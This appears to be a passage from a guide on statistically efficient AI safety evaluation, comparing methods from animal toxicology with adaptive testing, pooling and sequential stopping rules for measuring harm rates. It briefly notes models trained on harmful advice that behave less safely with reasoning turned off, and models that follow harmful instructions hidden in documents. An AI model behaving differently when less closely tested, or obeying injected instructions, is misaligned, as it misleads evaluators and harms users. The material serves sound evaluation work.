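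With reasoning switched on, models trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models' behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. An evaluator who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, could have passed a model that became less safe when an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

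Kaplan used paired comparisons and first ran a null test, in which two independent samples from the same model should show no difference. This is a simple check that the comparison does not itself produce differences. Pairing cancels a judge's biases if they affect both models equally, but it cannot reveal a change the judge cannot recognise. The study covered only two small models, and Kaplan induced the changes deliberately, so it does not show how common such interactions are. But the second reasoning setting is easy to add to a test, and the evaluator can divide the existing runs between the two settings if the budget does not allow more runs.

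## Using earlier results to test fewer items

Evaluators often have results from earlier models on the same items and can use them in place of some new runs. Toxicologists have similarly begun to replace control animals with records from earlier control animals. Old results can be misleading if test conditions have changed or if the new model behaves differently from earlier ones.

### Virtual control groups

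A standard toxicity study has three groups of animals given different doses of a drug and one control group given none, so a quarter of the animals are controls. Laboratories run these studies to fixed protocols and keep the results. A virtual control group is a set of past control animals that match the new study's animals in strain, sex, age, body weight and other respects. It can replace all or part of the new control group. VICT3R, a European project, has collected records of 101,029 animals from 6,444 studies for this purpose, according to *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data* (Dammann, Vaas and colleagues, 2026).

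So far the saving is mostly potential. *VICT3R Virtual Control Groups* (Bringezu) puts the project's reduction potential at "up to 25%", which is the share of animals that serve as controls. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has proposed accepting the method for one kind of study, in which researchers give rats a range of doses to choose the doses for a later, more important study. EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups* (2026) is based on eight rat studies that companies reanalysed with virtual controls. In each study, the highest dose without harmful effects stayed the same, although some individual findings disappeared and new ones appeared.

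In *Analysis of rat toxicology studies*, Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues (2026) at Roche ran a larger test with deliberately loose matching. They built 100 virtual control groups for each of 40 studies and checked whether these led to the same conclusions about liver enzymes and body weight as the real controls. All the virtual groups agreed with the real controls in 46.9% of comparisons, and all disagreed in 2.6%. In the rest, the virtual groups were split, but most agreed with the real controls. Disagreements were most common where the real controls had unusually high or low enzyme levels. Agreement improved when the researchers replaced only half of the real controls with virtual ones.

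A change in laboratory practice can do much more damage. Gurjanov, Kreuchwig and colleagues (2023), in *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, took a Bayer study in which the middle and high doses of a drug had raised calcium in rats' blood. They replaced its ten controls with random draws from past studies, 500 times over, and counted how often each original result reappeared:

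| Control group | Low dose (no effect) | Middle dose (rise) | High dose (rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 virtual, any anaesthetic | 52% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 virtual, same anaesthetic | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 real and 5 virtual | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Around 2017 the laboratory had switched its anaesthetic from carbon dioxide to isoflurane, and average calcium in control rats had dropped from 2.87 to 2.55 millimoles per litre. The drug raised calcium by only 0.12 at the high dose, so the older controls hid the effect. At the middle dose, comparisons with 15% of the virtual groups showed a significant fall instead of a rise. The standard data format does not record the anaesthetic, so the researchers had to look it up in the study reports. Keeping five real controls solved the problem without knowing which anaesthetic was used, because the researchers used those animals' calcium levels to exclude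 past animals that were too different.

Many laboratories guard against such drift by using only the last five years of data. Dammann and colleagues point out that a fixed period can include a shift or discard years of good data. They look for the most recent shift in the average and keep everything after it. In simulations, this method was reliable when the shift was moderately large and enough data followed it. Stricter matching also protects against drift, but it shrinks the pool. The Roche database, for example, has 119 descriptions of the liquid that carries the drug across 189 studies.

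### Stored results as a baseline

The closest counterpart in model evaluation is comparing a new version of a model with an old one. If the evaluator has kept the old version's result on each item, they only need to run the new version. This halves the number of runs and still allows a paired analysis.

The stored results are usable only if the harness, judge and settings have not changed. A stricter judge, like the new anaesthetic, would shift every new score and make the model seem to have changed. If the evaluator kept the old answers as well as the scores, the new judge can rescore them without new runs. A change in the harness is harder to correct. The evaluator can check for shifts by rerunning the old model on a random 50 of, say, 500 items, just as the toxicologists kept some real controls. The comparison then takes 550 runs instead of the 1,000 needed without stored results, but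 50 reruns will reveal only a large shift.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Earlier results can also show which items are worth running. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each model by its ability and each item by its difficulty and discrimination. In a safety test, the ability is how safely the model behaves:

> P = probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

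Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. If a is larger, this chance rises more steeply with ability, so the item better separates safer models from less safe ones. The evaluator estimates every a and b from a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each item. For a new model, they keep these values fixed and estimate only θ.

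Fisher information measures how much one answer is expected to narrow down θ:

> information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item provides the most information about a model's ability, θ, when the item's difficulty matches that ability. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimate of θ is about one divided by the square root of the total.

Suppose the current estimate of θ is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, which corresponds to information of 1/0.5² = 4. Three items remain:

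| Item | a | b | Chance of a safe answer | Information | Standard error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.490 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.457 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.496 |

Item B is the best choice. Item A matches the model's ability exactly but discriminates poorly, and the model will almost certainly fail item C. If the model answers B safely, the estimate rises to about 1.1. If it answers unsafely, the estimate falls to about 0.7, a larger change because an unsafe answer was less expected. The evaluator then recalculates the information for the remaining items and chooses again, a procedure called adaptive testing.

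### How many items the shorter tests need

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo and colleagues, 2024), an early application to language models, used past leaderboard results to select a fixed set of about 100 items per benchmark, rather than choosing items adaptively. It used these items to estimate a model's average score on the full benchmark.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) chose items adaptively. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six capability benchmarks, then tested six other models at many stages of training to predict their ranks on a different benchmark of the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for ten random items. With 500 items, the average errors were closer, at 8.3 and 9.1 places. On MMLU, the adaptive test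 predicted ranks better than random sampling did with fifty times as many items, and its results fluctuated less from one stage of training to the next.

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues objected to the whole approach, writing of a "false promise of item response theory" because shortened benchmarks made scores less stable. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for tinyBenchmarks, which had a fluctuation measure of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. Their adaptive test reduced it to 6.1, so they attribute the instability to the fixed choice of items. The adaptive test also contained fewer questions with a wrong answer key, averaging 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a test of 100 random MMLU questions.

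*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also chooses items by Fisher information and needs up to 90% fewer of them, as Pilditch (2026) reports in *Knowing When to Stop*. That saving applies to estimating ability, which differs from an average score. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores, such as a judge's mark on a scale, to produce rankings.

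Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method of Hofmann and colleagues to safety. For each of six benchmarks, they repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the item values from the others, and checked how well a short test ranked the ten. They measured agreement with the full benchmark by the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical:

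| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Much of the 99.9% saving on AIR-Bench came from how easy the ranking was. With 38 items, random sampling reached 0.93 and the adaptive test 0.94. Adaptive choice had no advantage on HarmBench, and it did worse than random sampling on SafetyBench, where it reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items while about 556 random items were enough for 0.90. A fixed set of 3,000 SafetyBench items drawn evenly from four levels of difficulty reached 0.91, so part of the problem may have been that the adaptive test chose too narrow a range of items.

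The six-item test also depended on about 467,000 earlier results from 82 models. If an evaluator had to collect these first, it would take a long time to save any runs. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend using the approach for benchmarks that many models will take, and running the full benchmark for a single evaluation. They also built fixed subsets, which needed slightly more items than the adaptive tests. With a fixed subset, two models answer the same items, so an evaluator comparing them can pair their scores.

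### Why a preserved ranking is not a harm rate

Three models with harm rates of 1%, 2% and 3% have the same ranking as three with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, so even a perfect ranking from a short test does not show whether a model's harm rate is below 5%. The evaluator also cannot estimate the harm rate from the share of safe answers in an adaptive test. The test keeps choosing items near the model's own level, so the share tends towards one half for safe and unsafe models alike.

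On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models answered safely more than 95% of the time, and Spagliardi and colleagues could still separate them by ability. A model at 95.7% and one at 99.9% were nearly five units apart on the ability scale. The scale is therefore useful for ranking very safe models, but a five-unit gap does not correspond to a fixed difference in the number of harmful answers.

An evaluator can turn ability back into a rate by calculating P for every item in the full benchmark and averaging the results. This works only if the old item values fit the new model. In the safety study, predicted and observed rates for individual items typically differed by up to 4 percentage points. Such errors can cancel in an average, but not if a new model is less safe than expected on many items.

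The most dangerous items to drop are those that no earlier model failed. They look uninformative because they do not separate past models. When building their fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With 77 models, this removes exactly the items on which every model had the same result.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests and every past model refused 950 of them. A shortened test uses only the other 50, and a new model helps with five of them. If the evaluator assumes the new model would refuse the 950, the estimated harm rate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. But if the 950 requests are in a language that earlier models understood poorly, the new model might help with 10% of them, or 95. The true rate would then be (5 + 95)/1,000 = 10%, twenty times the estimate.

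Hofmann and colleagues describe the same weakness at the other end of the scale. Items that no past model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot distinguish among them when a stronger model arrives. They recommend updating the item values regularly with new results. This is reasonable for a public leaderboard, but someone has to run newer models on the apparently useless items to discover that they have become useful, and the evaluator of a new frontier model may be the first who could.

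The published tests do not measure how serious this problem is for safety. Spagliardi and colleagues chose their ten held-out models at random from the same collection as the rest, so the results show how well the method works for similar models, not for the next generation. They warn that the item values depend on which models were tested.

They also acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. A model can refuse direct requests yet obey harmful instructions hidden in a document. AIR-Bench has 314 categories of risk, and a six-item test leaves at least 308 of them untested. They reply that shorter tests free money for a wider range of benchmarks. This is a good argument for screening many models, provided the evaluator spends the money that way. Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, also objects that a new or safety-critical test may have no past results from which to estimate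 item values, and may need to cover every item anyway.

### Pooling related categories

An evaluator without past results can still borrow information within the evaluation. A hierarchical model treats categories of request as related, each with its own harm rate, and estimates how much these rates vary. It then moves each category's estimate towards the overall average. Categories with little data move furthest. This is known as partial pooling, and the HiBayES framework (2025) applies it to language model evaluations. According to Pilditch, HiBayES gives better calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods. In a simplified form,

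> pooled estimate = w × category's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate
>
> w = variance between categories / (variance between categories + sampling variance)

Suppose the overall harm rate is 10% and the true rates of the categories have a standard deviation of 5 points. In one category, the model helps with 5 of 20 requests, or 25%. The sampling variance, calculated from the overall rate, is 0.1 × 0.9/20 = 0.0045, and the variance between categories is 0.05² = 0.0025. The weight w on the category's own rate is then 0.0025/0.0070, or 0.36, and the pooled estimate is about 15%. Pooling reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 4.0, which would take 56 requests without pooling.

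The saving depends on the category being typical of its group. If this one contains requests about nerve agents and its true rate is 25%, pooling has hidden a serious weakness. The model adjusts the weight when categories differ greatly, but it cannot estimate the differences well from only a few categories. Pilditch advises grouping results by every factor that may affect performance, and notes that coarse groups need less data but can hide differences in performance. A category that could justify stopping a release should have enough requests of its own, and the evaluator should report its raw rate beside the pooled one.

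Pooling improves the estimates for individual categories much more than it improves the estimate of the overall average. It also assumes that the items in a group are interchangeable before their results are known, so running only the items that look easy would bias every estimate that depends on them.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

To estimate an absolute rate, an evaluator can use old results as predictions and measure how wrong they are on a random sample of items. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Survey statisticians have long used a similar calculation. The estimate is

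> average prediction on N items + average of (actual score − prediction) on n other items

and, if the two sets of items are independent random samples, its variance is

> variance of the predictions / N + variance of (actual score − prediction) / n

For example, an evaluator has an old model version's results on 10,400 harmful requests and runs the new version on a random 400 of them. The old version helped with 12% of the other 10,000. Among the 400, the old version helped with 48 and the new one with 42. Eight of the 400 got help only from the old version, and two only from the new one. The average correction is (2 − 8)/400, or −1.5 percentage points. Adding it to the 12% gives an estimated harm rate of 10.5% for the new version.

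The variance of the predictions is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056. The variance of the corrections is 10/400 − 0.015², or 0.0248. The standard error is therefore

> √(0.1056/10,000 + 0.0248/400) ≈ 0.85 points

The 400 new results alone also give an estimate of 10.5%, but with a standard error of 1.53 percentage points. Without the old results, the evaluator would need about 1,300 new runs to match the precision of the combined estimate.

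The saving depends on how well the old version's results predict the new one's. If the two versions had differed on 28 requests, with only the old one helping on 20 and only the new one on eight, the standard error would be 1.35 points, barely below the 1.43 from new runs alone. Even worse predictions would increase the standard error, and the evaluator should then give them less weight or ignore them. But poor predictions do not bias the estimate as long as the sample is random. Predictions can also come from item response theory, a cheaper model or an automated judge whose scores the evaluator checks against human ones.

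Difficulty alone can be a useful predictor. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench, scores from random sets of 40 programming tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and weighting each group by its share of the full benchmark lowered this to about 5.5 points. Forty tasks then gave the same precision as about 67 random ones, while still estimating the average score.

A random sample would also have exposed the error in the example of the 950 requests. If the evaluator had run 100 of them at random, the new model would have helped with about ten. The sample has to include items that look uninformative, which an adaptive test avoids. However, a random sample can easily miss rare errors. If the old results are wrong about only one request in 1,000, a random sample of 400 will contain no such request 67% of the time. The observed corrections would then all be zero,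 and the calculated standard error would be far too small.

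## Stopping once the estimate is precise enough

Most of the designs described so far fix the number of runs before the test begins. In sequential analysis, which Russell and Burch included in their book, testers decide when to stop based on the results so far. Toxicologists have used it to cut one common test from as many as 100 animals to about seven. But checking the results repeatedly makes a misleading chance result more likely, so the statistical analysis has to allow for it.

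### From the LD50 test to the up-and-down procedure

The LD50 of a chemical is the dose that would kill half the animals given it, and regulators use it to classify hazards. In the classical test, which dates from 1927, experimenters gave groups of animals different doses and counted the deaths. According to ICCVAM, a US government committee that reviews alternatives to conventional animal tests, this took up to 100 animals. The OECD, which publishes international guidelines for testing chemicals, adopted a version in 1981 that needed as few as 30, and lowered this to 20 in 1987. CCAC's *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity* notes that the OECD has since deleted the test from its guidelines.

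One of the three replacements is the up-and-down procedure, which uses seven animals on average. Festing (2002), in *The Design and Statistical Analysis of Animal Experiments*, explains that such designs suit treatments with quick results, because each result decides the next dose. OECD's *Test Guideline No. 425 Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Give one animal a dose one step below the best guess at the LD50, or 175 mg per kg of body weight if nothing is known about the chemical.
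2. Wait, usually for 48 hours. If the animal survives, give the next one about 3.2 times the dose. If it dies, lower the dose by the same factor.
3. Stop when three animals in a row survive the highest permitted dose, or when the outcome reverses five times within six consecutive animals. Otherwise, stop once at least four animals have followed the first reversal and the results fit the estimated LD50 clearly better than higher or lower values. The maximum is 15 animals.
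4. Calculate the LD50 that makes the observed deaths and survivals most probable.

For example, suppose the first animal survives 175 mg/kg, the second dies at 550 mg/kg, and the next four repeat this pattern. That makes five reversals in six animals, so the test stops. The best estimate of the LD50 is √(175 × 550), or about 310 mg/kg.

The results from these six animals show little about how steeply deaths rise with dose. The calculation assumes that the animals' tolerances have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If so, a dose of about 21 mg/kg would kill 1% of animals. If the standard deviation were 1, the dose that kills 1% would be 1.5 mg/kg. The experts who reviewed the procedure for ICCVAM considered a supplementary test to measure the slope, but did not recommend it because the proposal had not shown how anyone would use the result. Similarly, an evaluator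 who adjusted the strength of an attack on a model until it succeeded half the time would learn little about weak attacks that succeed once in 100 attempts.

The reviewers judged that the procedure estimates the LD50 better than the 1987 test did, with fewer animals. They also found it slower, more expensive and more complicated. With 48 hours between animals, the sixth receives its dose ten days after the first. An evaluator can avoid most of this delay by starting many runs at once and checking the results after each batch.

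### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a general method for stopping tests early. It was a sensitive and economical way to test munitions, and the authorities kept it secret until the war ended.

Wald's test compares two possible rates. Take the earlier limit of 25%, and suppose the evaluator wants to pass a model whose harm rate is 10%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results so far at a rate of 10%, divided by their probability at 25%. It starts at 1. Each safe answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. If α is the accepted risk of passing a 25% model and β the accepted risk of failing a 10% model, the evaluator stops when

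The model passes if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16 and fails if it is at most β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 ≈ 0.21.

A model passes if its first 16 answers are all safe, and each harmful answer adds six items to the number needed to pass. It fails if two of its first three answers are harmful. On average, the test takes about 31 items for a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time and 18 for one that does so 25% of the time, compared with about 40 for the fixed design. No test with the same error rates has a lower average at either of these harmful-answer rates. A single test can still take more than 40 items, as about a fifth do for the 10% model.

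### Repeated looks at an ordinary test

Wald's thresholds allow for a look after every item, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, describes researchers who narrowly miss significance, add a few more animals, test again, and continue until they succeed or give up. He gives the chance of a false positive when two treatments do not differ and the researcher tests at the 5% level after every matched pair:

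| Pairs tested | Measurements such as weight | Yes-or-no preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Each look at the data gives random fluctuation another chance to cross the threshold, and the researcher stops the first time it does. The rates are lower for yes-or-no results because the first few pairs cannot reach significance.

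Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is less harmful, because a narrow interval does not in itself favour either conclusion. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends this for testing models on software tasks. His procedure recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run until it reaches a target width, without correcting for the repeated checks. For yes-or-no scores, however, the width depends on the observed rate. With a target width of 10 percentage points, a test using Wilson intervals stops after 35 runs if none is harmful, but after about 380 if roughly half are. A model that looks safe early on therefore gets less testing. If its true harm rate is 3%, about a third of tests will stop after 35 runs with an estimate of zero.

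### Planned interim looks

Medical researchers solved the problem by planning their looks at the data and using a stricter significance threshold at each one. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson, a statistician, with making this solution accessible to clinicians. He showed that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. According to Ludbrook, the threshold is 3% for two looks and 1.6% for five.

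Later methods divide the 5% unevenly. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first looks and leaves the final threshold close to 5%, so a trial that runs to the end loses little power. Lan and DeMets made the timing of looks more flexible by specifying how much of the 5% a trial may use as its data accumulate. US and European drug regulators endorsed such plans in 1998.

A plan with five looks would suit a model evaluation that runs in five large batches. Paired comparisons are particularly well suited to early stopping. Ludbrook recommends a method by Peter Armitage in which each matched pair counts as a preference for one treatment, and the test stops when the running total crosses a boundary. The method needs plenty of well-matched pairs and quick results, which clinical trials often lack but two models attempting the same items easily provide. The only laboratory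 example Ludbrook could find was his own trial of a preservative for cut roses, which crossed the 5% boundary after 11 pairs.

### Confidence sequences

Work on language models seems to have favoured methods that let evaluators check the results at any time, such as confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, contrast this with an ordinary interval, whose 95% coverage holds only if the number of questions is chosen in advance.

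One way to build such a sequence is to bet against every possible rate. Wald's multipliers are a suitable bet against 25%, because if the rate really is 25%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1:

> 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1

A stake of 1 that does not grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the betting continues. If it reaches 20, the evaluator can therefore reject a rate of 25%. Each candidate rate has its own bet, and the rates not yet rejected form the current interval. Here, 17 safe answers in a row would be enough to reject 25%, only one more than Wald's test needs to pass the model. The evaluator can also stop at any point for any reason.

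This freedom makes the intervals wider. With a standard construction for averages, the interval is at best about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one, so getting the same width takes about 2.4 times as many runs. Measuring a 20% harm rate to within 3 points took 683 items with a fixed design and would take roughly 1,600 with a confidence sequence. Confidence sequences save runs mainly when testing whether a rate is above or below a limit, and the rate turns out to be far from that limit.

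Hsu and Shekhar tried to narrow the intervals faster by using earlier models' results to choose informative questions. In some of their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random worked better. If a selection rule almost never picks certain questions, the answer to one of them gets a very large weight when it is picked. The bets then have to be small to remain valid, so the evidence grows slowly.

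*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) applies betting to paired comparisons. One of its examples compares a larger and a smaller GPT-Neo model on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, within ten groups of items in random order. A simplified version of the method multiplies the evidence for the larger model by 1.25 when only that model is right, and by 0.75 when only the smaller one is. After 161 items per group, the larger model was ahead in all ten groups.

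The same bet would work for the earlier comparison on 400 harmful requests, in which only model A helped with 24 and only model B helped with 8. By the last request, the evidence that B is safer would reach 1.25²⁴ × 0.75⁸, or about 21, just above the threshold of 20. The evaluator could have checked this evidence after every request. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to leaderboards, and *CELEUS* (2026) also uses running evidence to evaluate language models.

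### Whether the stopping rule matters

Many Bayesian statisticians think no correction is necessary, because their calculation does not use the reason for stopping. They start with a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible rates, and update it using the probability of the observed results at each rate.

Suppose a model gives two harmful answers to 20 requests, the second of them to the last request. The evaluator may have planned to send 20 requests, or to stop at the second harmful answer. If every harm rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is below 25% is about 93% under either plan. A frequentist test instead calculates how often a model with a harm rate of exactly 25% would do at least this well, which is 9.1% under the first plan and 3.1% under the second. The model therefore passes at the 5% level only under the second plan.

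Bayesians find it absurd that an evaluator's private intentions should change what the answers show. Frequentists object that a stopping rule can favour one conclusion. For measurements such as weight, a 95% Bayesian interval with a flat prior is the same as an ordinary 95% interval. If a company checked this interval after each of ten results, the interval would exclude the true value at least once 19.4% of the time. Bayesian intervals contain the true rate as often as stated when averaged over models whose rates follow the prior, but they may do so less often for a model exactly at the limit.

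The frequentist objection matters more for a release decision, because the company and the regulator may not share a prior and the company may want a particular result. An evaluator can still use a Bayesian stopping rule if they simulate it for a model exactly at the limit and count how often that model passes. The Bayesian argument is more persuasive for an internal estimate that nobody has an interest in skewing.

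### How optstop decides when to stop

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software, which Pilditch describes, uses Bayesian intervals to stop evaluations early. By default it calculates a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 97% probability according to the model and prior. It stops when

> upper end − lower end < δ

where δ is the target width. A δ of 0.05 means a precision of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

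The software applies this rule to single items and to groups. It stops repeating an item once its estimated success rate is precise enough. It also combines results from a group of related items, usually one model's results on one task, and skips all the remaining runs once the group's average is precise enough. If the interval has almost stopped narrowing, optstop can also stop before reaching the target precision.

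Pilditch acknowledges that the Bayesian argument does not strictly cover the item level, where the software adjusts the prior to the data. But he argues that this prior has little influence by the time sampling on an item stops, and that the more important decisions are made at the group level, where the prior is fixed. The items should also come in random order, which the evaluator has to switch on in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

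### The nine-part test

Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score at low, middle and high levels of performance. The yes-or-no scores came from GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems and GPT-4o on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The other scores came from writing tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 limited to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. Each of the nine evaluations had about 200 items with ten runs each. The software completed all the runs and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and full results on the same data:

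| Kind of score | Runs saved | Average difference from the full score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Marks in 11 ordered categories | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous marks | 93–97% | 0.011 |

Across all nine, the average saving was 81%. The average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and the largest was 2.2. Savings were largest for continuous marks because each one carries more information than a yes or no. For ordered categories, the software tracks the most common mark instead of the average, and the stopping point depended heavily on the order of the items. When Pilditch reshuffled the items, the savings for ordered categories rose to 96–97%.

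The savings also depend on how many runs were originally planned. Running each of the 200 items once would have saved 90% of the runs without any software. The four evaluations with the largest savings stopped before completing one full pass through the items. In a smaller trial with 100 items, five runs each and the same δ, optstop saved 60%.

Pilditch also calculated what a fixed number of runs would have achieved, using 100 random orderings of the items. At the points where optstop stopped, simple averages were within 1.7 points of the full result for yes-or-no scores and 0.3 points for continuous ones. Most of the saving therefore arose because the plan had more runs than the target precision required. Optstop is useful for finding a suitable stopping point when the evaluator does not know the variance beforehand.

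### Intervals that cover only the tested items

In a simulation with known rates, 94% intervals from optstop's statistical model contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the rate for a whole population of items.

The simulation's settings suggest a more specific cause. The interval describes the average success rate on the items tested, so it leaves out item variance, but the simulation compared it with the rate in the population the items came from. With ten runs per item, item variance was a tenth of run variance, so the interval was too narrow by a factor of √2. A 94% interval narrowed by that much would contain the population rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

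If this is right, the interval may be adequate for a claim about the requests in the test, but the evaluator has to add the item variance to make a claim about harmful requests in general.

The intervals never contained the true rate when it was exactly 0% or 100%, because the model keeps every item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%.

### The safeguard for low rates

When successes are rare, a long series of failures can narrow the interval before the first success appears. When estimated performance is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. The lowest score in the nine-part test was about 5%, so the safeguard never applied.

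Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with 2,000 planned runs. In one dataset, 0.65% of the runs were successes. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 runs and estimated a success rate of 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, the software continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. With larger multipliers, the software used 1,590 to 1,920 runs, with little further gain.

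In this experiment, however, the safeguard came on whenever estimated performance was below 10%, rather than the default 1%. With the default setting, the software might well have stopped after 120 runs, because the estimate of 2.7% was above 1%. An evaluator looking for rare behaviour should raise this threshold and try the settings on artificial data first.

The safeguard also applies only to low scores. If the evaluator records a harmful answer as 1 and a safe one as 0, a harm rate of 0.5% activates it. If the scoring is reversed, the same model scores 99.5%, and optstop treats it as a clear case that needs few runs. Safety evaluations should therefore record harmful answers as 1.

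### Choosing a stopping rule for a safety test

When an evaluation measures harmful behaviour, which none of Pilditch's nine did, stopping a whole group early can miss a rare failure. One of the writing evaluations would have stopped after 54 of its 200 items. In a test of harmful requests, the other 146 might include the only one that the model answers. It is safer to run every item once, then use early stopping only to save repeats.

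To test whether a harm rate is below a limit, an evaluator can control the risk of passing an unsafe model with Wald's test, planned looks or a confidence sequence. An evaluator who only wants to estimate the rate can stop when the interval reaches a target width. In both cases, the evaluator should write down the rule, the timing of the looks and the maximum number of runs before seeing any results. Without a maximum, testing a model close to the limit may take a very long time. If the evaluator reaches the maximum without a decision, the result is inconclusive and should not count as a pass in a safety test. The OECD's short test for chemicals that are probably harmless is similarly cautious. It uses at most five animals, and its designers deliberately made borderline chemicals more likely to fail.

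## Testing for harms that are rare

A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs will complete a 1,000-run evaluation without a failure about 90% of the time. If people then send it a million similar requests a day, about 100 of its daily answers will be harmful. Most of the methods described so far save runs by making better use of the variation in the scores, so they can't help when every score is the same. The evaluator then has to run more items, make failures more common, or rely on assumptions.

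### What a clean result shows

If each run independently has a probability p of producing harm, all n runs will be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a harm rate of p at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

> n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Estimate from 3/p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
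| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

The last column uses a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After n operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

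Kaur, whose red-teaming work is discussed earlier, gives the same figures for the three lower rates. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that could benefit from demand for more testing, but the figures agree with the 1983 rule to within half a percent.

These run counts are also minimums. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without harm, so it will usually fail a test meant to rule out a rate of 1%. To have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 0.075%, a thirteenth of the limit. Allowing one harmful run makes a model below the limit more likely to pass but raises the number of runs to 473. The evaluator has to choose between the two plans beforehand, for the same reason as with any other stopping rule.

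The rule of three can be too pessimistic when an evaluator combines several results. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 runs in each of ten equally common categories. The upper limit on the harm rate is 1% for each category, and averaging the ten limits gives 1% again. But pooling all 3,000 runs gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the overall rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds and can make comparisons between risks inconsistent.

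A Bayesian analysis can replace some runs with prior information. Without such information, the estimate depends heavily on which supposedly neutral prior the evaluator chooses. After 299 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using whatever prior information is available. An evaluator might, for example, count 2,000 clean runs of an earlier model version as evidence about the new one. This saves up to 2,000 runs, assuming the update did not introduce the harm being tested for.

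### Why pairing and repeats add little

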